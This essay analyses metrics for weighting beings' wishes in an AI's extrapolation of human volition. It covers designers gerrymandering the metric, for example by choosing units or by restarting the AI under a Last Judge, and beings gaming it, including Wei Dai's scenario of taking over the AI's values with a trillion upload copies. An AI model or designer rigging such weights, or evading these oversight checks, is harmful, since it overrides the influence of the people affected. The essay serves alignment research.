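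Wiley and Koene (2015) argue that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy are equivalent for preserving personal identity. Each metric gives the same final score after either one. But with $w = s$, a person's vote shrinks over months under gradual replacement and disappears in a single procedure under scan-and-copy.

A scan that leaves the brain intact adds a being without changing anyone's score. This raises the total weight from 0.95 to 1.9 under $w = m$ but leaves it at 1 under $w = s$. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from a book by the philosopher Susan Schneider, discusses a novel in which a company copies a dying man's mind into an android. The android receives his legal identity, and the original has to spend the rest of his life on the moon. Weighting by substrate share would instead give only the original a vote.

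**Moving memory.** Suppose memory is a fifth of her thinking and the device does all of it as well as before. If the device is part of her, she is now 80 percent biological and her mind works as it did. If it is a tool, all of her own thinking is still biological, but any test of her own mind has to be done without the device. The scores in that row assume that without it she would be 6 standard deviations below average in memory, which has an importance of 0.2.

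**New values.** She ends up like the human with engineered values among the six test beings. Substrate share doesn't register the change at all.

### Jumps in substrate share

The two rows for memory show how a change of category can move a score. Suppose the designer uses Clark and Chalmers's conditions, which include automatic trust, and the device's user checks its answers for a year, then stops one morning. Her $s$ falls from 1 to 0.8 and her $m$ rises from 0.67 to 0.95, though her brain and the device are the same as the night before. Her vote therefore falls by a fifth if it is weighted by $s$ and rises by about two fifths if it is weighted by $m$.

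A designer could remove this jump by counting the device in proportion to how often she accepts its answers unchecked, but someone would have to monitor how much she trusts her own memory. If she accepts 60 percent of the answers unchecked, $A$ would be 0.12 and $s$ would be $0.8/0.92$, or 0.87.

Redundant parts cause a different kind of jump. Suppose a woman has a complete artificial backup of her brain and a switch that transfers control between the two. If only the active system does any processing, flipping the switch takes $s$ from 1 to 0 and she loses her vote. Flipping it back restores her vote. She says and does the same things throughout. It would be absurd for the result of a vote to depend on which system was running when the AI measured $s$.

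The designer could stabilise her score by using the Shapley value, but it would split the credit equally, so she would lose half her vote for owning a backup she had never used. Averaging activity over a long period seems better. An idle backup would then leave $s$ unchanged, and one that ran her mind for a month each year would lower it by about a twelfth.

### Jumps in similarity

In one of Parfit's examples, the first two switches in the psychological spectrum would make him no longer upset by seeing people killed. He describes each switch as making only a small change, and this is a small part of becoming Napoleon, but it is a very large change in a person. If concern for others has an importance of 0.3 and a switch moves someone from the average to 5 standard deviations below it, $D^2$ rises to about 8.2 and $m$ falls from 0.95 to 0.66.

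A small lesion could have the same effect if it damaged the right circuit, as could a conversion that reorganised someone's values in an evening. Substrate share would stay at 1 in both cases. The jump in $m$ looks suspicious only if we measure the change by the amount of tissue involved. What the person cares about has changed a lot, and a good similarity score should reflect that. Whether the person should be given less weight as a result is a separate question.

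*Sorites on What Matters* (Pummer, 2022) uses "hypersensitivity" for cases where a slight difference of one kind makes a radical difference of another kind all by itself, as if uttering one more mild obscenity meant that someone deserved hell instead of heaven. It is less puzzling when a slight difference has a large effect by causing larger differences. Pulling a brick out of the middle of a wall can bring down the building because it disturbs the other bricks. A lesion that changes someone's values is like removing that brick.

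Extrapolation could similarly magnify small differences. Suppose two sisters have the same values, except that one's trust in strangers is exactly average and the other's is 0.01 standard deviations below average. Suppose also that each stage of the AI's extrapolation doubles this difference, because trust affects whom a person listens to and what she learns. After ten stages, the less trusting sister is about 10 standard deviations from the average. If trust has an importance of 0.1, her $m$ after extrapolation is 0.57, while her sister's is still about 0.95.

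This jump is harder to accept than the one caused by a lesion. The large difference between the sisters doesn't exist today, and it may depend on arbitrary details, such as the order in which the AI imagines them learning things. A designer could run the extrapolation many times with small variations. If one sister's score ranged from 0.5 to 0.95, it would mostly reflect the procedure, and relying on her present psychology would be safer.

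### Do graded weights solve the problem?

Replacing a yes or no answer with a weight from 0 to 1 doesn't fully resolve the paradox. Nobody has to say which neuron makes someone human, but somebody still has to justify the particular weights, which change if we count operations instead of neurons. Some logicians treat heaps similarly by letting truth come in degrees, so that "this is a heap" becomes slightly less true with each grain removed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard objection is that somebody has to justify those numbers too.

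Still, grading prevents a sudden large drop in weight for the woman on the first path. With $w = s$, she loses one 86-billionth of a vote at each step.

Small changes can still cause large jumps for some beings, because $s$ is a fraction and doesn't depend on how much thinking there is. If a technician removes cells one at a time from the dish among the six test beings, the dish keeps $s = 1$ until too few cells remain to think at all, and then it loses its whole vote. This raises the old question about heaps, since somebody must decide how few cells can think. The same jump happens in reverse as a fetus's brain forms. Multiplying $s$ by some measure of the amount of thinking would remove the jump, but it would also give people with smaller or slower brains less weight.

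Setting a minimum score introduces other large jumps in weight. A designer might want a minimum because very small weights add up. For example, 8 trillion simple programs with $m = 0.001$ would together outweigh 8 billion people with $m = 0.95$. The table compares three ways to exclude beings that score below 0.2.

| Score | Full vote from 0.2 upwards | Weight equals score from 0.2 upwards | Weight rises from zero at 0.2 |
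|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.21 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column uses $w = (\text{score} - 0.2)/0.8$. This excludes the simple programs, and weight hardly changes as a score crosses 0.2. The formula fits the "moderate discontinuity view" that *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) defends. On this view, no one can justify setting a threshold at one exact degree rather than a slightly lower one, so beings just above and just below it should differ only moderately in status. Any large difference between two beings should come mainly from how far they are from the threshold.

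The paper also answers the common reply that thresholds are merely vague. Suppose the designer treats beings from 0.15 to 0.25 as unclear cases and sends them to a panel. The designer must now defend two sharp lines, at 0.15 and 0.25, instead of one. For example, a being at 0.151 goes to the panel, but one at 0.149 does not.

Categories can also undo the benefit of grading. One way to protect infants and people with dementia was to give every living human a weight of 1 and score only everyone else. If the woman on the first path stops counting as a living human when half her neurons are gone, her weight drops from 1 to 0.5 under $w = s$, but only to 0.95 under $w = m$. The drop is much smaller when the metric scores people near the boundary close to 1.

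### Smooth weights and sudden decisions

Even perfectly smooth weights can produce a sudden change in what the AI does. The report's first example had an adult who opposed a plan at $-0.5$ and a hybrid with $s = 0.8$ who opposed it at $-0.2$. Suppose the supporter, at $+0.9$, is a woman who is having her neurons replaced. With $w = s$ the combined result is

$$V = 0.9s - 0.66$$

It is $+0.24$ while she is fully biological, so the plan goes ahead. It falls to zero when $s$ is about 0.73, after surgeons have replaced some 23 billion of her neurons. If they replace one more, the AI rejects the plan.

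Elections have the same property, since a single ballot can decide one. Near the switch, the arguments for and against have almost equal weight under the procedure, so little is lost if the result is wrong. This is somewhat reassuring if $v$ captures how much is at stake for each person, but much less so if it doesn't. Requiring a margin before the AI acts, as Yudkowsky's preference for caution suggests, only moves the switch, to about 0.84 for a margin of 0.1. If a plan can vary in size, as a budget can, the AI could instead make it larger as $V$ rises.

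### When a jump is justified

Some things do change suddenly, such as water, which freezes at a particular temperature even when it cools steadily. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that chemistry explains why. If whatever makes a being's wishes count also appeared or vanished at a particular point, the weight should jump there rather than change smoothly.

Research on falling asleep shows what the evidence might look like. Li, Ilina and colleagues (2025), in *Falling asleep follows a predictable bifurcation dynamic*, analysed the electrical activity of 1,011 people's brains as they fell asleep. They described each six-second stretch with 47 features, put the features on a common scale, and calculated how far the brain was from its state at the start of sleep, which is much the same kind of distance as $D$. On average, this distance stayed fairly level until about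 ten minutes before sleep and then dropped abruptly, with a tipping point 4.5 minutes before sleep.

A steep but ordinary curve might look similar, so the researchers also looked for a warning sign that systems often show before they tip. Each moment's distance did become more closely related to the previous one as the tipping point approached. The tipping-point model accounted for 96 percent of the variation in the group average. For individuals, it accounted for 69 percent on average among the 603 whose sleep was steady enough and whose data the model could fit.

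To defend a jump in weight, a designer would need results like these for hybrids. The results should show that in-between states are rare or unstable in many people, and the jump should appear in measurements that don't depend on the metric. Falling asleep also involves a tipping point, but nobody thinks people should lose their votes while they sleep, so the designer would also have to explain why the change matters.

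Parfit finds that the evidence is against a sharp line between one person and another, because psychological connections can weaken by any amount. The evidence would have supported a sharp line if brain damage up to some level left people fundamentally the same, any further damage produced a completely new person with no psychological connection to the old one, and nobody ever found a case in between. Parfit's finding is a reason to expect gradual change when someone's memories or values change piece by piece, but it doesn't rule out sudden changes in particular abilities.

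Consciousness may be different. Pummer considers a patient who is anaesthetised very gradually. It may be hard to say when she loses consciousness, but it seems that at each moment there either is something it is like to be her or there isn't. Mogensen's reply to Chalmers depends on denying that consciousness is all-or-nothing in this way.

Replacing neurons could not by itself show whether consciousness is lost along the way. Parfit notes that whoever wakes up in the physical spectrum will believe that they are the original, so asking them is no help. If function is preserved exactly, every test of behaviour will give the same result before and after. The evidence would have to come from a theory of consciousness that had been confirmed in other cases and that predicted a loss at some stage of the replacement. If it predicted the loss at $s = 0.3$, then $w = s$ would give 0.4 of a vote to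 someone who was fully conscious and 0.2 to someone who felt nothing.

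## How could the people who define a metric bend the result?

A being's weight can also jump because the designer changes the definition, even if the being stays the same. This makes room for gerrymandering, which in politics means drawing voting districts to help one side. A designer could do much the same by choosing the boundary of a mind, or the unit for measuring it, to get a favoured result.

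### Counting the choices

Anyone defining substrate share has to choose a unit, a boundary and a kind of tissue. The unit could be neurons, operations, watts, bytes or causal contribution. The boundary could be the skull, all permanently attached devices, or everything the being reliably uses. The tissue could be the original brain, the person's own cells, any human cells or any living cells. These choices give $5 \times 3 \times 4 = 60$ versions. If we replace the single operations unit with five units, one for each earlier estimate of the brain's operations per second, there are $9 \times 3 \times 4 = 108$.

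Functional similarity can be defined in far more ways. Suppose the designer has ten possible features and can leave each one out, count it once or count it twice. That gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations. One leaves out every feature, and another 1,023 count every included feature twice, which gives the same score as counting each of them once. Removing these leaves 58,025 different weightings. With four kinds of baseline (the average person, the nearest human, the human range and typical distance), there are 232,100 versions.

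Most of these choices make little difference to most people's scores. Someone who relies on no devices has $s = 1$ under all 60 versions of substrate share. The choices matter for hybrids, who may decide the result of a close vote.

### One vote among 100 beings

Suppose 30 unmodified humans want plan A, while 45 hybrids and 25 uploads want plan B. With equal votes, B wins 70 to 30. With $w = s$, the humans still have 30 votes and the uploads have none, so B wins only if each hybrid scores more than 30/45, or two thirds. In the table, every hybrid has the same brain and implant as the woman whose biological share the report calculated in several units.

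| Unit | Each hybrid's $s$ | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons and artificial units | 0.90 | 30 | 40.5 | B |
| Operations, with the brain at $10^{15}$ per second | 0.91 | 30 | 41 | B |
| Operations, with the brain at $10^{13}$ per second | 0.09 | 30 | 4 | A |
| Power | 0.29 | 30 | 13 | A |
| Stored bytes, lower estimate for the brain | 0.50 | 30 | 22.5 | A |
| Stored bytes, higher estimate for the brain | 0.9999 | 30 | 45 | B |

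A designer who wants A can choose power and say that watts are easy to measure, while one who wants B can count neurons and say that this is the simplest method. Both explanations are true and neither designer has to falsify a measurement, so an auditor who checked every number would find nothing wrong.

Similarity can produce the same reversal. Suppose the hybrids think 6 standard deviations faster than the average person, and the uploads 10 standard deviations faster. In everything else, both are as close to the average as a typical person. The score is $m = e^{-D^2/20}$, as before, and each unmodified human scores 0.95. The designer promises to treat all features equally and chooses only how to list them.

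| Features, all equally important | Each hybrid's $m$ | Each upload's $m$ | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, emotion | 0.40 | 0.08 | 28.5 | 19.8 | A |
| Speed, fear, affection, grief | 0.61 | 0.28 | 28.5 | 34.5 | B |

Splitting emotion into three features cuts the weight of speed from a half to a quarter, and B wins. Giving every feature equal weight is not neutral, because the weight of each part of the mind depends on how finely somebody divides it. The designer could also set the weights directly, and the result changes when speed counts for about a third.

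The facts still limit what a designer can do. If the uploads ran at ordinary speed, each would score 0.95 and together they would contribute nearly 24 votes. B would then win even if speed were the only feature. If the hybrids' implants were so small that $s$ was above two thirds in every unit, no choice of unit could make A win. A different baseline still might, since, as Dai argued, the result can depend entirely on the prototype.

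### How much searching is too much?

Yudkowsky discussed this danger in 2004 when considering fallbacks, such as the idealised human, that programmers might use if humanity's real volition turned out badly. He would call it gerrymandering to go through acceptable solutions "looking for one that suited you alone especially well".

He would allow the programmers about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. One bit is a choice between two options, so a choice among three is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6 bits. He thinks they should be extremely reluctant to make sixteen tries, which would be 4 bits. By the same calculation, choosing freely among the 60 versions of substrate share would be 5.9 bits, and choosing among the 232,100 versions of similarity would be 17.8 bits.

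Yudkowsky is more relaxed about searching for a workable definition of what humanity "wants", but he sets five conditions:

- The search looks only for agreement among people's wishes.
- It covers a small number of possibilities.
- It accepts a definition that is good enough and doesn't hunt for the best one.
- The definition doesn't force agreement where there is none.
- A "Last Judge", somebody trusted to look at the outcome, checks that it makes sense.

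His example is a search that varies how far to extrapolate and tries two orders for the steps. The condition about agreement is the most useful for a metric of humanness, because it separates the reason for choosing a definition from what the definition would lead the AI to do. For example, a designer could look for a unit that gives stable scores from week to week, but not for one that makes A win.

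The limit on tries offers less protection. Three tries may give a designer little influence over the whole future, but deciding a vote between A and B takes only one bit of influence. A designer who may try measuring in neurons, then operations, then watts can get either result. The designer could also secretly test all 60 versions on a spreadsheet before the first official try.

The Last Judge and the programmers can stop the process, but they may not adjust it while it runs. Yudkowsky writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Someone could still steer the result by repeatedly stopping the AI and restarting it with a new definition, so the limit on tries has to apply to restarts too.

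### Would a capable AI object?

Dearnaley suggests that the AI itself might reject a rigged rule. In his example, somebody tries to teach every AI that citizens are the descendants of William Rockefeller Sr., whose son John founded Standard Oil. They make the rule a strong starting assumption when the AIs learn human values, but not a permanent goal. Dearnaley expects that a sufficiently smart AI would sooner or later tell them that the rule is extremely convenient for their dynasty but doesn't fit the rest of human values, history, law or biology.

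That is plausible for a rule about one family. It is less so for a choice between neurons and watts, because a designer can give a respectable argument for either without mentioning anyone who benefits. The AI would have to work out why the designer preferred one of them. It would also have to be free to question the rule, and Dearnaley deliberately excludes from the example the case where the rule is part of the AI's permanent goals.

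Dearnaley wants a criterion that leaves as little room for manoeuvre as possible, but his own leaves some because it covers beings that "primarily" belong to a species with evolved drives. Suppose a designer took this to mean that more than half of a being's cognition is biological, and suppose the uploads qualify as accurate emulations. If the designer counts neurons, the hybrids also qualify and B wins 70 to 30, but if the designer measures power, the hybrids don't qualify and A wins 30 to 25.

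### The three-fifths clause

Article I of the United States Constitution contains the best-known fraction of this kind in politics. It divided seats in the House of Representatives among the states by counting all free persons, including servants bound for a term of years but excluding "Indians not taxed", and adding "three fifths of all other Persons", who were enslaved people. A state's number of seats also helped determine how many votes it had in choosing the president.

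Enslaved people could not vote, so the extra seats went to the people who held power over them. Rael calculates in *A Compact for the Good of America?* that southern states had 30 seats in the first Congress, or 46 percent of the House, and would have had 18 without the three-fifths clause. After the census of 1790, the clause gave them 14 extra seats and cut the North's lead in the House from 19 percent to 8.6 percent. Rael also cites research finding that the clause changed the results of over 55 percent of recorded House votes between 1799 and 1801.

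Historians often add that the clause made Thomas Jefferson president in 1800. Rosin (2018) doubts this in *The Three-Fifths Rule and the Presidential Elections of 1800 and 1824*, because without the clause Congress would probably also have chosen a different number of people per seat. Rosin projects that if enslaved people had not counted at all, John Adams would have won with one seat per 27,000 people, Jefferson would have won 71 to 70 with one per 28,000, and they would have tied with one per 29,000. The effect of the fraction therefore depended on another technical choice, much as the hybrids' votes depend on the unit.

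The three-fifths clause set how enslaved people counted toward a state's seats in the House, not how human they were. Teaching American History's *The Three Fifths Clause* points out that free African Americans counted as whole persons and that southern delegates wanted to count enslaved people fully. Enslavers had a reason to stress the humanity of the people they enslaved, because counting them brought more seats. According to Commonplace's *Not “Three-Fifths of a Person”*, people debating the clause in 1787 and 1788 usually described it as a ratio, with five slaves counting the same as three free people. James Madison did write of the slave as "divested of two fifths of the man", but he was defending a compromise between treating enslaved people as persons and as property.

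The analogy between the three-fifths clause and a weighted vote fails because a higher $w$ gives a hybrid's own wishes more influence, whereas a higher fraction in the Constitution would have given enslavers more influence. Enslaved people would have been better off with a fraction of zero than with three fifths, and worse off with a fraction of one.

The clause is more like the earlier example of a company with a million agents that share its owner's wishes. At a weight of 0.6 each, the agents would give the owner 600,000 extra votes. Anyone who sets a weight for manufactured minds should ask how human they are and who controls their wishes.

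The Constitution also contained a partial check on exaggeration. The same count determined each state's share of any direct taxes, so a state that gained seats from a higher count would also owe more if Congress imposed such a tax. A weight in an AI's decisions would have no comparable check unless the designer added one.

### Blood quantum

Blood quantum is the fraction of a person's ancestry that comes from a Native American tribe. Federal agents once assigned these fractions, and most tribes in the United States now use some form of this calculation to decide who can be a citizen, as Mabie (2026) explains in *Crow Legislature rejects bill to expand enrollment*. Citizenship determines whether a person can vote in tribal elections, use certain health services and apply for some scholarships.

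The required fraction varies with the purpose and with who sets it. A 1934 law, now in Title 25 of the U.S. Code, defines "Indian" to include members of recognised tribes who are of Indian descent, certain of their descendants who lived on reservations, and anyone else with "one-half or more Indian blood". A 1939 rule denies certain loans to anyone with less than a quarter. A tribal member with one eighth therefore counts as Indian under the 1934 definition but can't get one of these loans. Among the three recognised Cherokee tribes, the United Keetoowah Band requires a quarter, the Eastern Band a sixteenth, and the Cherokee Nation only descent from someone on an official roll.

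A minimum fraction can shrink a community even if its way of life continues. If one person has a blood quantum of 1 and each generation has children with people from outside the tribe, the fraction falls to 1/2, 1/4 and then 1/8. If the minimum is 1/4, the great-grandchildren are ineligible, however closely involved they are in the tribe. Mabie's *Blood quantum, lineal descent and beyond* (2026) reports that tribes using the measure face declining enrolment.

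In October 2026 the legislature of the Crow Tribe in Montana debated a bill that would have made more people eligible for membership, and voted it down. Supporters said the tribe's continued existence depended on the change, while opponents worried about straining federal funding. A group's existing members may have good reasons to keep a strict definition, but they also have to share resources with anyone they admit. Unmodified humans would be in a similar position if they set the weight given to hybrids.

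A minimum substrate share for voting could shrink an electorate in the same way. If the minimum were $s = 0.5$ and implants did a little more of people's thinking each decade, most people could eventually lose the vote without anyone dying or wanting different things.

The analogy is limited, though. Blood quantum measures ancestry, which a person can't change, while substrate share measures what a person's mind runs on today. A tribe's minimum also controls who can become a citizen, but a citizen who barely meets it has the same vote as any other. Most importantly, tribes are sovereign nations deciding who their own citizens are. AI designers who wrote a metric would be deciding the standing of people who might never have accepted their authority.

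### Fixing the definition in advance

One remedy is to publish the whole definition before anyone knows what result it will give. Scientists do something similar when they register a study plan before collecting data. A designer who had publicly committed to counting neurons could not switch to measuring watts after learning that the hybrids wanted B.

The commitment would have to cover every detail. Naming "operations per second" as the unit is not enough without an agreed estimate of how many the brain performs. The commitment would also have to come early, since even without polling anyone, a designer could guess that hybrids will want access to implants and that uploads will want computing power, and choose a unit with those disputes in mind. Extrapolation makes such guesses harder, because nobody knows what people would want after long reflection. The best time to settle the definition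 is therefore before the AI extrapolates anyone's wishes.

The drawback is that an early definition may contain honest mistakes. If engineers later found that a new implant did most of a person's thinking with only a thousand units, a commitment to count units would prevent them from correcting the score. A designer could also publish rules for making corrections, and leave the corrections to people who don't know how a change would affect pending decisions.

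### Choosing behind a veil

The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if choosing them without knowing what position you will occupy. Yudkowsky has a simple version of this. He imagines Dennis, who thinks he should own the world, and asks what policy other people would recommend if their names were deleted from the advice. He also asks what he would tell al-Qaeda's programmers if they were building a superintelligence, and tries to follow that advice himself. Neither side could persuade the other to extrapolate only its own group, whether Muslims or people like Yudkowsky, so both would recommend including everyone.

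Deleting names would stop Dennis, but it wouldn't stop someone who chose watts, since "measure power" contains no names. A full veil of ignorance is stronger. A designer with an equal chance of being any of the 100 beings would have a 70 percent chance of getting her way with equal votes and a 30 percent chance if the metric used power. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would protect the worst position and not just go by the probabilities. That reasoning also counts against substrate share, because it gives uploads no vote.

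A designer who uses a veil of ignorance to choose a metric fairly still has to decide who is behind the veil. Someone who believes that uploads have no experiences will leave them out, on the grounds that nobody could turn out to be one. Someone who includes every program that might conceivably have a mind could find that trillions of simple programs outnumber everyone else. The veil is a good way to choose fair rules for a group once we know who belongs to it, but a metric of humanness is supposed to help decide who belongs.

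### Natural and contrived categories

Another remedy is to reject definitions that look contrived. Nelson Goodman, who also criticised similarity, invented the word "grue" to show why this is difficult. Something is grue if it is green and first examined before 2050, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore seems to support two predictions about emeralds first examined after 2050, that they will be green and that they will be blue.

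The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on the starting vocabulary, since somebody who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", would need a date to define "green". His solution was to prefer words that people have already used successfully in many predictions.

David Lewis held instead that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words we use. The most natural ones, such as mass and charge, belong to fundamental physics, and things that share them are genuinely alike. The longer the definition needed to build another property from these, the less natural it is. If Lewis is right, we also have a principled reply to the ugly duckling theorem, because some ways of grouping things count for more than others.

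A preference for natural categories would rule out the crudest gerrymanders, such as a metric that counted an implant by its artificial units if surgeons installed it before 2050 and by its watts if they installed it later. It would also exclude the rule about Rockefeller's descendants, or at least require a reason for choosing that family.

Lewis's standard would not settle the vote between A and B, because neurons, operations and watts are all reasonably natural. It might even favour watts, since energy is much closer to fundamental physics than neurons are. But a property can be natural without being relevant to whose wishes should count. Power is one of the stranger units for this purpose, because using it gives people more weight for having efficient implants.

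Goodman's solution has trouble with hybrids and uploads for another reason. Until now, nearly everyone with a living human brain has also had a broadly human psychology. Past uses of the word "human" therefore fit both metrics about equally well, just as the emeralds examined so far fit both "green" and "grue". The metrics give different answers only for new kinds of being, and neither metric is contrived enough to reject.

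## What happens when beings change themselves to gain weight?

Publishing a definition early keeps its designer from bending it later, but it also shows everyone else how to score well. If the AI counts neurons, hybrids can add neurons. If it measures similarity, a company whose software scores 0.4 can look for the cheapest way to reach 0.6.

The economist Charles Goodhart pointed out in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law was later given its usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) suggests that the social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem first. Goodhart pressure is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once beings benefit from scoring well on it.

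### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms, and uses $G$ for the goal and $M$ for the measure. Here $G$ would be whatever makes a being's wishes count, and $M$ its biological share or similarity score.

In the regressional case, $M$ equals $G$ plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for noise that raised them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Suppose a company builds 1,000 artificial minds and submits the one with the highest measured $m$. If the measurement errors and the real differences between the minds follow bell curves of the same width, about half of the winner's lead over the average is error. Similarly, a hybrid could ask ten clinics to estimate her $s$ and submit the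 highest estimate. *Embedded Agency* treats this as the easiest form to counter, because a designer who knows how large the errors usually are can discount high scores accordingly.

Extremal failures, in which a measure tracks the goal well in ordinary cases but stops doing so at the extremes, are harder to foresee. Among people alive today, a brain made entirely of living tissue nearly always supports a human mind, but the easiest way to build something with $s = 1$ is to grow neurons in a dish. For similarity, the extreme case is a being built to match the average exactly, which scores higher than any real person.

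Causal failures happen when someone acts on a correlation and changes it by doing so. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a planner uses measurements of wind speed to decide where to put windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind. Living brains usually come with human motives because both result from being born and raised as a human. If a government paid for grafts of brain tissue in robots, the robots' $s$ would rise, but they still wouldn't have had a childhood. People who are good at naming other people's feelings often care about those feelings too. Training an AI to name feelings would raise its score for that skill but might not make it care more.

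In an adversarial failure, someone exploits a measure for their own goals. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them for the money. A hybrid who attached neurons that do no thinking, or a chatbot that pretended to be nervous, would be doing much the same to gain weight.

How bad this gets depends on the size of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the equation $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the law is weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, a few errors are enormous, and $M$ and $G$ are negatively correlated among the top scores, so a higher score there tends to mean a lower $G$. Deliberate gaming seems likely to produce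 errors of this kind, since most beings won't try it and a few will try very hard. Neither $s$ nor $m$ can exceed 1, which limits what one being can gain, but there is no such limit on how many beings one person can make.

### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

In Wei Dai's story *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, set in 2045, Dr. Evil is losing a race to build the first superintelligent AI. His rivals will start extrapolating humanity's volition in a week, giving everyone equal weight. Dr. Evil can already upload minds, but his uploads run too slowly to help him win the race. He decides to upload himself and make a trillion copies, which would leave the rest of humanity with less than 1 percent of the weight.

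He has storage for only a few hundred uploads, but a trillion identical files compress to little more than the size of one. Since the AI might not count identical copies separately, he gives each copy one unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still share almost all their information, so there is barely enough room for them.

Weighting by similarity wouldn't stop Dr. Evil. If each copy had $m = 0.7$, together they would have 700 billion votes against about 7.6 billion for everyone else. Weighting by biological share would stop him, because every copy would score zero, but so would people who uploaded themselves without trying to gain votes. The AI could instead ignore minds that aren't running, which would exclude the archived copies. However, he might run each copy briefly, and the rule would also exclude cryonics patients, whom Yudkowsky includes in his base.

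Some commenters doubted that the plan would work. One argued that each copy would want to rule the world, so Dr. Evil would have created a trillion rivals. The copies would be rivals if he wants power for himself, but they would all agree if he wants the world arranged in a particular way. Another commenter suggested that the AI could commit in advance to deleting the copies of anyone who tried this. Dai asked by whose values that would be an improvement, since Dr. Evil would hold 99 percent of the weight by then. The commenter conceded that the AI would stop later attempts but not one that had already succeeded.

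Other replies proposed different ways of counting:

| Rule | What the trillion copies get | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Count each copy only for its unique hours of experience | About 3.3 million votes | More copies still bring more votes |
| Count each further copy with the same goals for a tenth of the one before | At most 10/9 of a vote in total | Ordinary people who share a goal would shrink too |
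| Weight minds by the computing they will do | Little, if they stay in the archive | People who can afford more computing get more votes |
| Group similar minds together | Slightly more than one vote | Large, uniform communities lose nearly all their influence |
| Leave out uploads in the first round | Nothing | Honest uploads have to hope for admission later |

The first row assumes that a person has had 300,000 hours of experience and that each copy has one hour of its own. The commenter who proposed this rule then rejected it because ten trillion copies would be enough to overwhelm everyone. By the same figures, though, ten trillion copies would count as only 33 million people, and Dr. Evil would need 2.4 quadrillion to match a population of 8 billion. That is 300,000 times as many as he would need if each copy counted as a full person, which might well be enough to prevent the attack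 in practice.

Grouping similar minds gives the most influence to unusual ones, which is nearly the opposite of what weighting by $m$ does. One commenter compared it to an election with one vote per party, in which a fringe group would have almost as much say as the Democrats. Another worried that the AI might count all the followers of a religion as about one person. Sharing a single vote among the copies of one original person would avoid this, because a mind's share would depend on where it came from rather than what it believes.

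A being might also copy itself for reasons other than gaining weight. One commenter imagined a scientist who splits himself into trillions of branches to test hypotheses and merges them when he has the answer. If the AI started counting before he merged them, he would take over the future by accident, and a rule against intentional cheating would not prevent this. Nor would any rule about copies prevent what another commenter called an easier hack, killing everyone who disagrees.

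Dai had come to suspect that the principle of giving people what they want, with equal weight for each individual, was seriously wrong, and he wasn't mainly asking for a way to fix it. Neither metric resolves this concern, because each determines only how much weight one being gets, not how many beings there are.

### When a change is worth its cost

Few beings could make a trillion copies of themselves, but many could make small changes to themselves. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. The Contestant can then change some of his features, at a cost, before the Jury applies the rule to him. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection $-1$, so if he would otherwise be rejected, he changes when he can get accepted at a cost of less than 2.

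Their example is a school that knows children from homes with many books do better. If the school counts books when deciding whom to admit, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

With graded weights, a being gains from a change if

$$U \times (w_{\text{after}} - w_{\text{before}}) > c$$

where $U$ is what a full vote is worth to it and $c$ is the cost. Suppose a hybrid values a full vote at \$100,000, and a graft that costs \$3,000 would raise her $s$ from 0.80 to 0.85. With $w = s$ the graft is worth \$5,000 to her, so she buys it. If the rule gave a full vote from 0.9 upwards and nothing below that, this graft would be useless, but she would pay almost \$100,000 for one that got her to 0.9. Graded weights give nearly everyone a small reason to change, while a threshold gives beings just below it a large one.

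One vote among billions would rarely alter a decision, so most people might not spend much to give theirs more weight. But a maker who owns a million artificial minds could raise all their scores with a single software update. Makers are therefore likely to game the measures more than individuals are.

The Jury can respond by raising the threshold. Suppose a school wants families that would own more than 50 books anyway, and admission is worth the price of 100 books to each family. The school should require 150 books. Families that would own more than 50 will buy the rest, and families that would own fewer will find doing so too expensive. The school then admits the right children, but their parents have paid for a lot of useless books.

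*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) finds that the best rule for the institution imposes a high burden on the people it judges, and that some groups may be able to game the rule more easily than others. If the designer raised the required biological share, honest people with small implants would have to buy tissue they didn't need just to keep their votes, which would be easier for rich people.

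Raising the bar is also simplest when costs behave as they do for books. Hardt and colleagues get their main results for "separable" costs, where each state has its own cost and moving to a state with a lower one costs nothing. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this unrealistic because it implies that, for any two states, moving in at least one direction costs nothing. Throwing books away costs nothing, but adding and removing brain tissue both require surgery. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for costs in general, finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

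In tests on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, a method that anticipated gaming did better than a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming and the estimates of how hard gaming was were rough. Spammers can easily reword a message, but if they remove the link to their malware, the message no longer serves its purpose. This suggests that a good metric would rely on features like the link, which beings can't change without giving up what they want, but biological share contains no such features.

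### Buying biological share

A hybrid with 86 billion neurons and 86 billion artificial units has an $s$ of 0.5 if the designer counts units. She could raise it to 0.67 by growing another 86 billion neurons in a tank, connecting them to her brain and leaving them idle. If the 45 hybrids in the earlier vote all started at 0.5 and each grew slightly more idle tissue than this, the winner would change from A to B. Each further addition of the same size would raise $s$ by less, and she would need eight extra brains' worth of neurons in total to reach 0.9.

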